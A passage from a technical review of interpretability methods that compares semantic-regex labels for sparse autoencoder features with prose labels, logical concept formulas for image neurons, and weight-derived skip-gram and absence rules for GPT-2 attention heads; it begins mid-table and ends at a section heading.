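| Clarity | 0.68, 0.70 (met) | 0.57, 0.59 (met) | 0.47, 0.45 (met) |
| Detection | 0.81, 0.86 (met) | 0.79, 0.86 | 0.79, 0.85 |
| Fuzzing | 0.83, 0.88 | 0.77, 0.86 | 0.79, 0.85 |
| Responsiveness | 0.83, 0.87 | 0.76, 0.82 | 0.76, 0.79 (met) |
| Purity | 0.66, 0.78 | 0.58, 0.77 | 0.59, 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 0.37, 0.52 | 0.38, 0.49 | 0.28, 0.40 |

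Semantic regexes met the margin in five of the 18 comparisons: clarity on all three sets of features, detection on GPT-2 Small, and responsiveness on the larger Gemma dictionary. The gaps in purity and faithfulness run from 0.11 to 0.19, which is far too large to treat the methods as equal on those measures, though missing the margin doesn't by itself prove that a method is worse.

Even the detection result is borderline, because the rounded means differ by exactly 0.05. On Boggust and colleagues' online results page, which lists 1,838 results per method for GPT-2 Small, the detection gap is 6.4 percentage points.

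Semantic regexes did better against token-act-pair, the weaker prose method. They scored significantly higher on clarity in all three sets, and on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness for GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma dictionary. But they averaged lower than both prose methods on purity in every set.

This pattern may arise because the labels are slightly too narrow. Text written to fit a narrow label usually activates the feature, so clarity stays high. But the label misses some passages where the feature fires, which lowers the other scores. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini may have misread the notation when it judged passages. The published averages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

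If unfamiliar notation were the main problem, a stronger model should narrow the gap. Boggust and colleagues repeated most of the tests with GPT-4o on 520 GPT-2 features and concluded that the relative results stayed the same, but their numbers are less favourable to semantic regexes. The gap to max-acts shrank slightly on detection and fuzzing, but grew from 0.02 to 0.05 on clarity and from 0.04 to 0.07 on responsiveness. Token-act-pair improved enough to overtake semantic regexes on detection and fuzzing (by only 0.01 each) and on responsiveness (by 0.06), and its lead on purity grew from 0.05 to 0.10. Both GPT models date from 2024, and current models may well handle a new grammar better.

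The two methods also differed in more than language, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. Max-acts used 20 passages per feature, a 60% threshold for marking tokens, and a sampling temperature, which controls how random the explainer's output is, of 0.7. Semantic regexes used ten passages per feature, a 30% threshold, and a temperature of 1.0.

Fuzzing is a particularly poor measure for comparing languages. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a language model rephrase prose labels without changing their meaning, then scored every version. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between features, where 1 would be perfect reliability. It was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection on the two models they studied, but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. A score that changes with a label's wording is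 weak evidence of which language is better. Averages over many features are usually steadier than scores for single ones, so the fuzzing results still have some value, but detection deserves more weight.

### Shorter labels and repeated labels

Semantic regexes have a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for max-acts and 55 for token-act-pair. One max-acts label begins "The presence of the sequence 54 indicating a year, time, or numeric reference". The semantic regex for the same feature is [:symbol 54:].

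The two prose methods differ in length much more than token-act-pair and semantic regexes do, so the prompt affects length more than the grammar does. Some prose labels are long because the prompt didn't ask for short ones. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) quotes a label that begins "This feature in a sparse autoencoder detects patterns of commas" and goes on to mention lists and sequences. A semantic regex could express this as @{:context list:}([:symbol ,:]), but "commas in lists" is shorter.

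The stronger result is that semantic regexes are more consistent than prose labels. Boggust and colleagues took five random features per layer of GPT-2 Small, about 65 in all, and labelled each one five times from different random samples of its activating passages. Semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for token-act-pair labels and 0.0% for max-acts labels. Consistency matters to them because models often contain several features that do the same job, and researchers who trace a behaviour through a network want to find and merge them. For example, two features in different layers of Gemma 2 2B both fire on the token "Advertisement". Their prose labels are "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", while both semantic regexes are [:symbol Advertisement:].

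Exact repetition is a harsh test for prose because the same idea can be worded in many ways. Van der Ben and colleagues also relabelled features from fresh random samples of passages and compared the labels by meaning, using the cosine similarity of text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). The average similarity was 0.89 on one model and 0.88 on the other, compared with about 0.94 and 0.95 for deliberate paraphrases. Even unrelated short texts tend to have high embedding similarities, so 0.89 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Still, prose labels probably keep much more of their meaning from one run to the next than the 0.0% rate of exact repetition suggests. The advantage of the fixed grammar is that a program can find matches by comparing strings, without choosing a similarity threshold.

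### Does the same label mean the same function?

Identical labels could also be a sign that a language is too coarse. Let P(s) be the probability that the explainer writes the label s for a feature when it sees a random sample of that feature's passages. The probability that two runs agree is

Σ P(s)²

For two different features, with label probabilities P and Q, the probability of getting the same label is

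Σ P(s) Q(s)

An explainer that labelled everything [:field text:] would score 100% on both. Consistency is only useful if the first number is much higher than the second, and the 33.6% is an estimate of only the first. Comparing randomly chosen features wouldn't be enough, because they rarely resemble each other. It would be more informative to compare features that are similar but distinct, like those behind the 101 "plural nouns" labels in McCann's data.

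Prose can fail in the opposite direction, by giving different labels to features that behave alike. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines five features from one SAE whose labels all concern coffee, such as "references to cafes and coffee culture". The experiment used ten terms chosen to fit each label, including "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for the cafe feature. The features responded to coffee terms in general, including those chosen for the other labels, so readers could learn little from the wording about how the features differ. If an explainer had labelled all five [:field coffee:], the similarity would have been obvious.

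But a shared label can hide differences between features. The same paper notes that a single San Francisco feature in an SAE with one million features corresponds to two features in an SAE with four million and eleven in one with 34 million. If all eleven had the label [:field San Francisco:], nobody could tell from the labels what the largest SAE had added.

A semantic regex also leaves out part of a feature's function. It describes the text on which the feature fires, but not what the feature makes the model do next. Two features could both fire on "Advertisement" and have different effects, one making the model start a new paragraph and the other making it mention a product. Semantic regexes did clearly worse than max-acts on faithfulness, the only metric that tests such effects. Boggust and colleagues suggest that future languages could distinguish features that track the input from those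 that shape the output.

Matching labels therefore work best as a shortlist of feature pairs to test. A researcher who finds two features with the same label can run both on the same passages, see how closely their activations agree, and then change each one to compare the effects. The labels reduce the number of pairs to check, which matters because a dictionary with 65,000 features has about two billion possible pairs.

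### Complexity across layers

Every label is built from a short list of parts, so a program can count the parts. Boggust and colleagues generated labels for 1,000 features in each layer of the same SAEs and treated the number and type of parts as a measure of a feature's complexity. Many labels in early layers have only one basic part, such as [:lexeme run:]. Later layers have more labels with several parts, such as [:symbol born:][:field location:][:field date:], an example from their conference slides. As depth increases, the average number of parts rises, lexemes become less common, and fields, the most abstract of the three basic parts, become more common.

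This agrees with earlier research that found more abstract representations in later layers, which is some evidence that the measure works. But the measure is crude, since it counts [:field human rights legislation:] as one part, just like [:field color:]. It also counts a feature that fires on several unrelated words as complex because its description is a long list of alternatives, even though the feature may only be a mixture of simple things. A rise in the average could partly reflect more of these mixtures in later layers.

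Prose labels also allow this kind of analysis, although less neatly. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) sorts prose labels by counting keywords. Words such as "substring" and "letter" indicate a feature that responds to surface form, while "phrase" and "construction" indicate one that responds to structure. The counts differ systematically between features that reappear when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start and features that don't. Ma and colleagues used their own structured format to trace complexity and polysemanticity across layers. A fixed grammar makes counting more reliable because it always uses the same word for the same kind of feature, such as "field", whereas a keyword search of prose labels misses synonyms.

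### English inside the brackets

Boggust and colleagues acknowledge limits in the language, including that they never specified whether symbols are case-sensitive. The explainer sometimes writes [:symbol fruit:] and at other times [:symbol fruit:]|[:symbol Fruit:], so a reader can't tell whether the first was meant to exclude "Fruit". A flag for case would solve this but make the grammar slightly longer.

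Another problem is that one feature can have many correct labels. [:symbol German:] and @{:context Germany:}([:symbol German:]) will usually match the same text. Programmers use style guides to deal with the same problem, and Boggust and colleagues suggest using them here. Some labels counted as inconsistent in their test may have been equivalent in this way, so the 33.6% could understate how often the explainer reached the same hypothesis.

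Short labels can also leave out too much. The label [:field musician:] describes a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift, but most readers would expect it to fire on "guitarist" as well. The user study found a similar problem with two other very short labels. Boggust and colleagues propose adding subcategories, as in [:field musician.name:].

Polysemantic features remain hard to describe. Alternation can handle a simple mixture, as in [:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]. For more complicated features, the explainer produces long lists that follow the grammar but explain nothing, such as one that joins "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and an arrow, all in the context "syntax". An auditor can at least search for labels with many alternatives and set them aside, whereas a smooth English sentence might hide the same confusion.

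Finally, models make mistakes in the language, both when they write labels and when they grade them. Boggust and colleagues mention these errors but don't say how often they occur. Faulty examples may cause some of them. The prompt for the clarity test includes [:topic German Language:], although the language has no "topic" part, and two worked examples in the explainer's prompt leave out a colon. The paper's illustration of context uses [:symbol color:] to match "Green Party", which only works if "symbol" should have been "field". A program that checked the grammar would catch the first two kinds of error but not the third, because [:symbol color:] is grammatical.

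The deeper limit is the field itself. In the examples that Boggust and colleagues give to models and readers, the same notation stands for several different relations:

| Field | What it covers | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| [:field color:] | "red", "blue" | members of a category |
| [:field run:] | "jog", "sprint" | words close in meaning |
| [:field human rights legislation:] | "called on Dutch", "to do more to protect human rights" | phrases on a topic |
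| [:field Capitalized Word:] | "Staff", "Christ" | spelling |

Readers have to guess which relation applies, though they can often guess correctly. [:field pizza:] is as unclear as "pizza-related" about whether mozzarella counts, and [:field run:] may or may not include "walk". The grammar of a semantic regex removes most of the ambiguity about how the parts of a label fit together, but the words inside a field remain nearly as vague as they are in ordinary English. Semantic regexes are most precise for features that respond to particular strings in a particular order, which also tend to be the easiest features to describe in prose.

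### Work since publication

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated the benchmark, and most new labelling methods still produce prose. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains the explainer using feedback from feature activations, but like *SAEVerbalizer*, it produces ordinary English.

Some researchers restrict the style of their labels without adopting a grammar. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), which uses SAE features to study how certain large models divide work among specialised subnetworks, prints a prompt that bans labels of the form "xxx-related", "xxx words" and "xxx things". Under its rules, a label should read "medical symptom description" instead of "medical stuff", and "sentence-ending punctuation" instead of "punctuation tokens". Such rules take almost no effort to add and are meant to prevent the vague phrases that Huang and colleagues complained about. Comparing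 semantic regexes with prose written under similar rules would show how much the grammar itself contributes. Neither prose method in the benchmark had a list of banned phrases.

In the most similar work from 2026, *Routing Without Embeddings*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues used ordinary regular expressions, which are more exact because a computer can run them without a language model. They grouped the 16,384 features of a Gemma 2 2B SAE into 128 families of features that tend to be active in the same documents. Claude Opus 5 wrote a few candidate patterns for each family, based on the features' prose labels and typical tokens. A program ran each pattern on about 13,000 documents and measured how well the pattern's output ranked the documents by the family's activity. Claude used these scores to revise the patterns, and the researchers kept the best one for each family.

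Lu and colleagues wanted to use the patterns for routing, the task of choosing which language model should answer a query. Their 128 patterns reached an average accuracy of 76.43%, against 76.41% for the best neural text encoder they tested. These accuracies are weak evidence of how faithfully the patterns describe the features, since simple word statistics reached 75.70% and always picking the single best model gave 73.50%. The patterns also describe whole families and whole documents, so they could not label individual features.

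The method does show that when a program can run a label, the explainer can test and correct its own hypothesis many times, because checking a pattern against thousands of documents takes very little computation. A semantic regex that contains a field or a context, by contrast, needs a language model to judge each passage. Lu and colleagues avoided this by telling Claude to look for surface patterns such as punctuation, capitalisation and formal notation and to avoid lists of topical words, but that means giving up most of what fields are for.

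## Logical formulas over a fixed list of concepts

A semantic regex such as [:field color:] needs a language model to decide which words count as colours. Other methods start from a dataset in which people have already marked the examples of each concept on a list. A label is a formula that combines these concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and a program can work out exactly which parts of the dataset it covers. The evidence, mostly from networks that classify images, suggests that a formula can have an exact meaning and still misdescribe a neuron, especially when the right concept isn't on the list.

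### Annotated concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT

An early method, Network Dissection, gave each neuron the single concept that fitted it best. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allowed logical formulas instead. They studied 512 neurons in a late layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and streets. Each neuron has a separate activation at every position in an image. The concepts came from ADE20K, a collection of images in which people have outlined objects and their parts. With scenes and colours included, there are 1,105 concepts.

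Mu and Andreas count a neuron as firing on the 0.5% of pixels where its activation is highest. Let N be the set of those pixels and M(L) the set of pixels that the formula L covers. The score is their intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(L) = |N ∩ M(L)| / |N ∪ M(L)|

The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose six pixels show a white table's leg, the same table's top, a dark chair's leg, a dark table's top and two white chair legs. The neuron fires on the first three.

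| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| white | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| table | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
| leg | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| table AND white | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| (leg AND NOT white) OR table | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |

The concept "table" shares two pixels with the neuron, and together they cover four, so its IoU is 2/4. Adding "white" removes the dark table and raises the score to 2/3. The last formula covers all three pixels where the neuron fires and only one where it doesn't. (The zeros and ones for the neuron and the three concepts come from an abstract example in La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*. The names are invented.)

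The average IoU on the real network was 0.059 with one concept per label and 0.099 with up to ten. One neuron's best single concept was "bullring", which scored 0.05. A ten-concept formula that lists several kinds of sports field and excludes football fields scored 0.17 for the same neuron. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the rest fired on at least some unrelated things.

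An average IoU of 0.099 is low, equivalent to an F1 score of about 0.18 (F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)). This is partly due to the threshold, because a neuron that counts as firing on only 0.5% of pixels can't have a high IoU with a concept like "sky" that covers a far larger area. Even so, most of these formulas look exact but describe their neurons only roughly.

### Formulas that beam search misses

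With about 1,200 concepts, there are too many formulas to score one by one. If each step can add a concept with AND, OR or AND NOT, the number of formulas with up to three different concepts from a list of 1,198 is

1,198 + 3 × 1,198 × 1,197 + 9 × 1,198 × 1,197 × 1,196 ≈ 15 billion

Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of those with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this until the formulas reach the maximum length. This is fast, but it misses any good formula whose first part scores poorly.

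The six pixels show how this happens. A search that keeps only two formulas at each step keeps "table AND white" (2/3) and "white OR leg" (3/5) at length two. It discards "leg AND NOT white", which covers one pixel and scores 1/3. The best formula in the table starts with the discarded one, so the search never reaches the best formula and ends at 2/3 instead of 3/4.

La Rosa and Gilpin found a way to guarantee the best formula. For each partial formula, their program calculates the highest IoU that any extension could reach. If this is lower than a score already known to be achievable, the program drops the partial formula and all its extensions. They compared the results with beam search on an annotated dataset whose concepts often overlap, as "white" and "table" do. Beam search had returned a suboptimal formula for 9% of neurons in ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet, three standard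 image networks.

The problem is smaller than these percentages suggest. For DenseNet, 27% of the "suboptimal" formulas had the same IoU as the optimal one and differed only in how they connected the concepts, so about 28% of all its neurons had a label that scored below the optimal one. Among the neurons where the two methods disagreed, the average IoU rose only from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet and from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet. Researchers often treat neurons with an IoU below 0.04 as uninterpretable. La Rosa and Gilpin also kept five formulas per step, while Mu and Andreas kept ten, and a wider search should miss fewer optimal formulas.

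Formulas with equal scores are still a problem for readers. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal method returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The first implies that the neuron ignores a ball pit in a dining room, and the second implies that it would fire on one. Both formulas have exact meanings, but the dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so they cover the same pixels and the data can't show which is right. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second formula, although the data supports it no better than the first.

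### Concept induction

Description logic offers a different way to find a formula. In concept induction, the user supplies a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples and a knowledge base K, which is a collection of facts and general statements. The program looks for a class expression E such that

K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P

K ⊭ E(n) for every n in N

The sign ⊨ means "entails", so E must follow from the knowledge base K for every positive example and for no negative one. Suppose K states that every skyscraper is a building, that image a shows a skyscraper, that image b shows a building and that image c shows a sofa. If a and b are positive and c is negative, "Skyscraper" fails because it doesn't follow for b. "Building" works because K states it for b, and it follows for a because every skyscraper is a building. For a negative example, it is enough that E doesn't follow from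 K, even if K can't prove E false. If an annotator forgot to mark a building in image c, the program would therefore treat c as having none.

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied this to a network that sorts images into ten kinds of scene. Their knowledge base was a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. They linked each ADE20K image to it by matching the names of the annotated objects to class names. For each of 64 neurons in a late layer, the positive examples were images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative examples were images that reached at most 20%. ECII, a program that uses shortcuts to handle such a large hierarchy, then generated class expressions. When no expression separates the two sets perfectly, ECII ranks them by coverage, the share of all examples that an expression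 classifies correctly.

Some labels combine two classes, such as "footboard ⊓ chain". Taken literally, this describes a single thing that is both a footboard and a chain. It is meant to describe an image that shows a footboard and a chain, which would be ∃shows.Footboard ⊓ ∃shows.Chain in the notation used earlier for "Senator Diaz". The short version works only if readers know that "footboard" stands for "image with a footboard", so even a logical label can depend on an unwritten convention.

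Dalal and colleagues treated each label as a hypothesis and tested it on new images. They searched Google Images for the label, ran the results through the network and counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of the images activated the neuron. This confirmed labels for 20 of the 50 neurons that were ever active. On held-out images, 19 of the 20 neurons had significantly higher activations for their own label than for the others.

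This check was needed because coverage barely distinguished good labels from bad ones. Coverage was above 0.96 for every active neuron. "Paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, yet none of the 87 new images for that label activated the neuron. Coverage was probably this high because negatives far outnumber positives. With five positives and 1,000 negatives, an expression that matches no images would have a coverage of 1,000/1,005, or 0.995.

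GPT-4 did better on the same test. It wrote short phrases based on the object names from positive and negative images, and 27 passed. These included only 14 different labels, compared with 19 for concept induction. Many were broad, such as "Kitchen" and "Bathroom", which are also among the network's ten output classes. Dalal and colleagues see the greater variety as an advantage of concept induction. But broad labels may be correct for neurons so close to the output, and someone who wants as many accurate labels as possible would choose GPT-4.

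The test also has two weaknesses. First, it ignores how often the neuron fires on other things. The neuron labelled "central reservation" fired on 96% of images for that label and on 85% of images for all the other labels. The "crosswalk" neuron did much better, at 89% and 29%. But if one image in ten shows a crosswalk, the probability that an image which activates this neuron shows one is

(0.1 × 0.89) / (0.1 × 0.89 + 0.9 × 0.29) ≈ 0.25

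*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) addresses this by attaching an error margin to each label, which indicates how likely an image that activates the neuron is to fit the label.

The second weakness is that it is unclear what counts as activating a neuron. An earlier version of the work, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), sets the threshold at 80% of the neuron's maximum, which makes it 8.72 for the crosswalk neuron. In the 2024 results, 43 of 47 held-back crosswalk images count as activating that neuron, but the average activation is 4.17. If 43 images had reached 8.72, the average would have been at least 7.9. The percentages probably count any activation above zero, which is a much lower threshold.

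### Background cues in crop photographs

*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, November 2026) is the largest application of concept induction to neurons so far. It studies networks that recognise crops, weeds, flowers and plant diseases. Such networks can often classify an image correctly from a small patch of background, a tendency known as contextual bias. Networks trained to tell crops from weeds classified about 91% of 20-by-20-pixel patches correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

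Dalal and colleagues wanted to know which visual properties of these patches the neurons respond to. Wikipedia classes are little use for describing soil, so the team built their knowledge base from numerical measurements of edges, texture and shape, and divided the range of each measurement into intervals. A label might give a range for one measure of striped texture, such as 0.105 to 0.150. Such a label is precise, but few readers could picture the patch it describes.

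The study covered five datasets, four network designs, three depths and five patch positions, which gave 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements. The program found a class expression for 77,027 of them, and 48,013 were suitable for testing on held-out images. A combination passed if the neuron's activation was significantly higher on images that fitted the label (p < 0.05) and the difference was at least of medium size. A medium difference means that a fitting image activates the neuron more than a non-fitting one in about two out of three comparisons. In total, 13,164 combinations passed, which is 27.4% of those tested and 12.5% of all combinations. If none of the labels fitted, about 2,400 tests would reach p < 0.05 by chance, so most of the associations are probably real.

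| Dataset | Accuracy on patches above chance (percentage points) | Pairs validated |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford-102 flowers | 0.7 | 28.0% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 | 40.5% |
| Cassava | 13.6 | 19.2% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 | 22.0% |
| WeedCrop | 41.1 | 29.0% |

The validation rate shows no clear relationship with contextual bias. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.1, although five datasets are too few to rule out a real relationship. An auditor therefore shouldn't use the number of well-labelled neurons to judge whether a network relies on the background. The validation rate depends heavily on whether the available measurements suit the neurons. It fell from 40% in the middle layers to 12% in the deepest ones, where neurons tend to respond to more abstract things than edges and texture. The validated labels also describe associations, and Dalal and colleagues didn't test whether those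 neurons influence the network's decisions.

### When the right concept is missing

The main objection to all these methods is that the search returns the best formula it can build, whether or not any good formula exists. Mu and Andreas give a clear example. One neuron got the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks like a random mixture. The images show that it responds to vertical rails, for which the dataset has no annotation. An auditor who saw only the formula might well dismiss the neuron as polysemantic. Of the 88 neurons that Mu and Andreas considered meaningful, 28 had formulas like this, with a common visual theme but no obvious relation between the words. (Concepts that humans have no word for are a separate problem, since "vertical rails" is ordinary English.)

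In the agricultural study, all 7,759 class expressions produced from one family of shape measurements were "Thing", the class that contains everything, so the failure was easy to see. A specific but misleading label is more dangerous because readers can't tell from the label that anything is wrong.

The label also depends on the probe dataset, the annotated images on which researchers run the network. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons of one network twice, once with ADE20K and once with Pascal. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. Neuron 239 was a "pool table" neuron according to ADE20K and a "horse" neuron according to Pascal. Polysemantic neurons, with each dataset bringing out one of two real meanings, are probably not the main reason, because a neuron's score for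 the label from the other dataset was usually below 0.04. The datasets contain very different things, with dogs appearing in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images.

Formulas can score highly even when the dataset is a bad match for the network. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) took a network trained only to identify bird species and labelled its neurons with ADE20K, which mostly shows rooms and streets. One of the best-fitting concepts was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, more than three times the average that Mu and Andreas reported. The formula accurately described the neuron's behaviour on ADE20K but was useless for understanding what the neuron does when the network identifies birds.

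### Larger lists, new images and automatic annotation

A larger list of concepts doesn't help when annotators didn't mark the relevant part of an image. The 2024 study by Dalal and colleagues used two million Wikipedia classes, but its images are linked to those classes only through the objects that annotators marked. The program can use the class hierarchy to generalise from "skyscraper" to "building", but it can't detect vertical rails that nobody marked. A larger list also gives the program more ways to fit the examples by accident.

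A short list can work well if it matches what the network learned. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tested neuron labels with images generated from them. The score is the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more than an ordinary image does, so 0.5 is chance. The paper compared three methods on six networks. INVERT, limited to one of the dataset's own labels per neuron, scored between 0.73 and 0.96. CLIP-Dissect, which chose from about 20,000 common English words plus the dataset's labels, scored between 0.78 and 0.95. MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions, scored between 0.44 and 0.65.

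This is the best evidence here in favour of a fixed vocabulary, but it has limits. Five of the six networks had learned to predict the categories on INVERT's list. On the sixth, which had learned from images without category labels, INVERT scored only 0.73, compared with 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect. All the neurons came from a layer close to the output. INVERT also chooses its labels by maximising the same kind of score that the evaluation uses. MILAN produced labels such as "white areas" and "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw, and today's language models would presumably write better ones.

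Another reply is to test each label on images that the search never used. This test rejected the paper towels label and 29 others in the scene network. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), by Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, reports that the method also transfers to a second image collection, SUN2012. New images are a stronger test than held-out images from the same dataset, which lack the same kinds of images. For example, many of the crosswalk images that failed to activate the crosswalk neuron were computer-generated, unlike the photographs in ADE20K. But when a test rejects a label, the user still has to find a better one.

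Automatic annotation does more to solve the problem. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user write any list of concepts and used a segmentation model, a network that divides an image into labelled regions, to mark them in every image. On the scene network, the resulting formulas fitted about as well as those from human annotations. For the strongest activations, average IoU was 0.079 with the model's annotations and 0.070 with human ones. One neuron was labelled with "trade name", "brand name" and similar concepts, although its images showed shop windows. When the researchers added the missing concepts and reran the search, the new formula included them and had a higher IoU. Adding a wrong concept does little harm, since the search leaves it out if it doesn't fit.

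The method also worked better on the bird network. La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how relevant the concepts in each label were to the network's task. Labels based on automatic annotation of bird images averaged 4.30, compared with 1.51 for labels based on ADE20K.

However, automatic annotation loses some of the exactness that made formulas attractive. "Shop" now means whatever the segmentation model marks as a shop, rather than the pixels that human annotators marked, and the model makes mistakes, such as labelling vertical tanks as arcade machines. For the strongest activations, only 56% of the concepts in the labels were the same under human and automatic annotation, though some of the differences were trivial, as when "CD player" became "video player". Users can look at the marked regions and correct the list of concepts, but they first have to notice that something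 is missing.

### Formulas for text

A program can annotate many concepts exactly in text, which is an advantage over images. Mu and Andreas used this in a second experiment, with a small network that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their list of concepts had the 2,000 most common words and the parts of speech, marked separately for each sentence, plus four measures of how many words the sentences share.

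The formulas revealed shortcuts. One neuron fired mostly when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, and it pushed the network towards "contradiction". The better a formula fit a neuron, the less accurate the network tended to be when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60), whereas in the image network the correlation was positive, at 0.31. Mu and Andreas's explanation is that no simple rule about words can settle whether one sentence contradicts another, so a neuron that fits such a rule is probably a shortcut. A list of surface features is therefore useful to an auditor looking for crude shortcuts.

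But IoU scores for text need careful interpretation. One neuron's formula had an IoU of 0.586, far higher than the other examples, but Mu and Andreas called the neuron unclear. The formula requires a noun in the first sentence and rules out a few words, such as "sleeping" and "nobody", in the second, so almost any pair of sentences fits. If a neuron fires on 60% of inputs, a formula that covers every input scores 0.6, so IoU means little unless readers also know how often the neuron fires.

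That network is tiny and old by current standards. Neither compositional explanations nor concept induction has had a comparable test on the SAE features of a large language model. La Rosa and Gilpin leave transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to future work. They also warn that their optimal search slows down on text like this, where nearly every item has several annotations. Words and parts of speech would cover only the simplest features. To cover topics, tone or intentions, someone would have to annotate a large body of text, most likely with a language model. The meaning of each concept would then depend on that model's judgment, as the meaning of a field in a semantic regex does.

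## Expressiveness: what a restricted language cannot say

A restricted language may be unable to describe a feature because it lacks the necessary grammar or vocabulary. Its labels may also become too long to read, as prose labels can. The hardest cases are features that depend on the absence of a word, on a count or on a concept nobody has named. These cases suggest that restricting the language does lose something, but mostly things a designer could add. Prose labels tend to leave out the same things, even though English can express them.

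### Rules inside an attention head

Most labels are based on passages in which a feature fires. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) instead works from the weights of GPT-2 Small. It studies attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one.

Let xᵢ be the activations at token i. The head first calculates how much attention the current token t pays to each token i up to that point. It then adds up what those tokens contribute:

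aₜᵢ = exp(xₜᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xₜᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ)

yₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ W_V xᵢ

Training sets the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. The attention weights aₜᵢ add up to 1, so any attention that one token attracts is lost to the others. The rules follow from these formulas in three steps:

1. An output feature with direction u fires at token t if yₜ · u is large enough. By the second formula, yₜ · u is the sum of aₜᵢ (W_V xᵢ) · u over all the tokens.
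2. An SAE splits each xᵢ into input features with directions dₖ. Each input feature k therefore has a fixed value score, (W_V dₖ) · u. A positive score pushes the output feature up and a negative score pushes it down.
3. The same substitution in the first formula gives an attention score for every pair of input features. It measures how strongly a token with feature q attends to a token with feature k.

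If q attends strongly to k and k has a positive value score, the output feature follows a skip-gram rule and fires when q comes somewhere after k. For example, one first-layer feature fires on "then" when "If" came earlier.

An absence rule arises when another input feature attracts more attention than k and has a negative value score. Friedman and colleagues found a feature that fires on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears. The value scores are 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter". Suppose the head divides its attention in the ratio 4 to "://", 5 to "twitter" and 1 to everything else, which contributes nothing. (The ratio is invented.) The totals are then

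without "twitter": (4 × 0.119) / 5 ≈ 0.095

with "twitter": (4 × 0.119 − 5 × 0.007) / 10 ≈ 0.044

The total falls by more than half, almost entirely because "twitter" draws attention away from "://". A feature that needs 0.05 to fire would fire on other web addresses but not on Twitter's.

The same competition for attention produces counting rules. Suppose each mention of "games" has an attention weight of 1 before normalization and contributes a value of 1, while the rest of the text has a total weight of 3 and contributes nothing. After n mentions the output is n / (n + 3), so a feature with a threshold of 0.5 first fires at the third mention. Friedman and colleagues show a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. If one word raises a feature's activation and another lowers it by the same amount, the result depends on which word appears more often.

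### How well the rules fit

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each attention head and tested 100 features per head. They report that around 100 skip-gram rules, joined by "or", describe a majority of the features well. The fit is worse in later layers, which also need more rules.

The test was lenient, because it compared the strongest passages with random inactive ones. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favours recall over precision.

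Friedman and colleagues give different figures for absence rules: over a fourth of first-layer features in the abstract, over a third in the introduction, and a majority in the results section, perhaps because that section covers all layers. These counts come from the weights, so they show that a suppressing feature exists but not how often it matters. In real text, 5% to 25% of the passages that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the suppressor, and activations were lower in those passages. For first-layer features, they also inserted the suppressing word into matching passages, and activation fell further with each copy, which is good evidence that the suppression is real.

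### What the strongest passages hide

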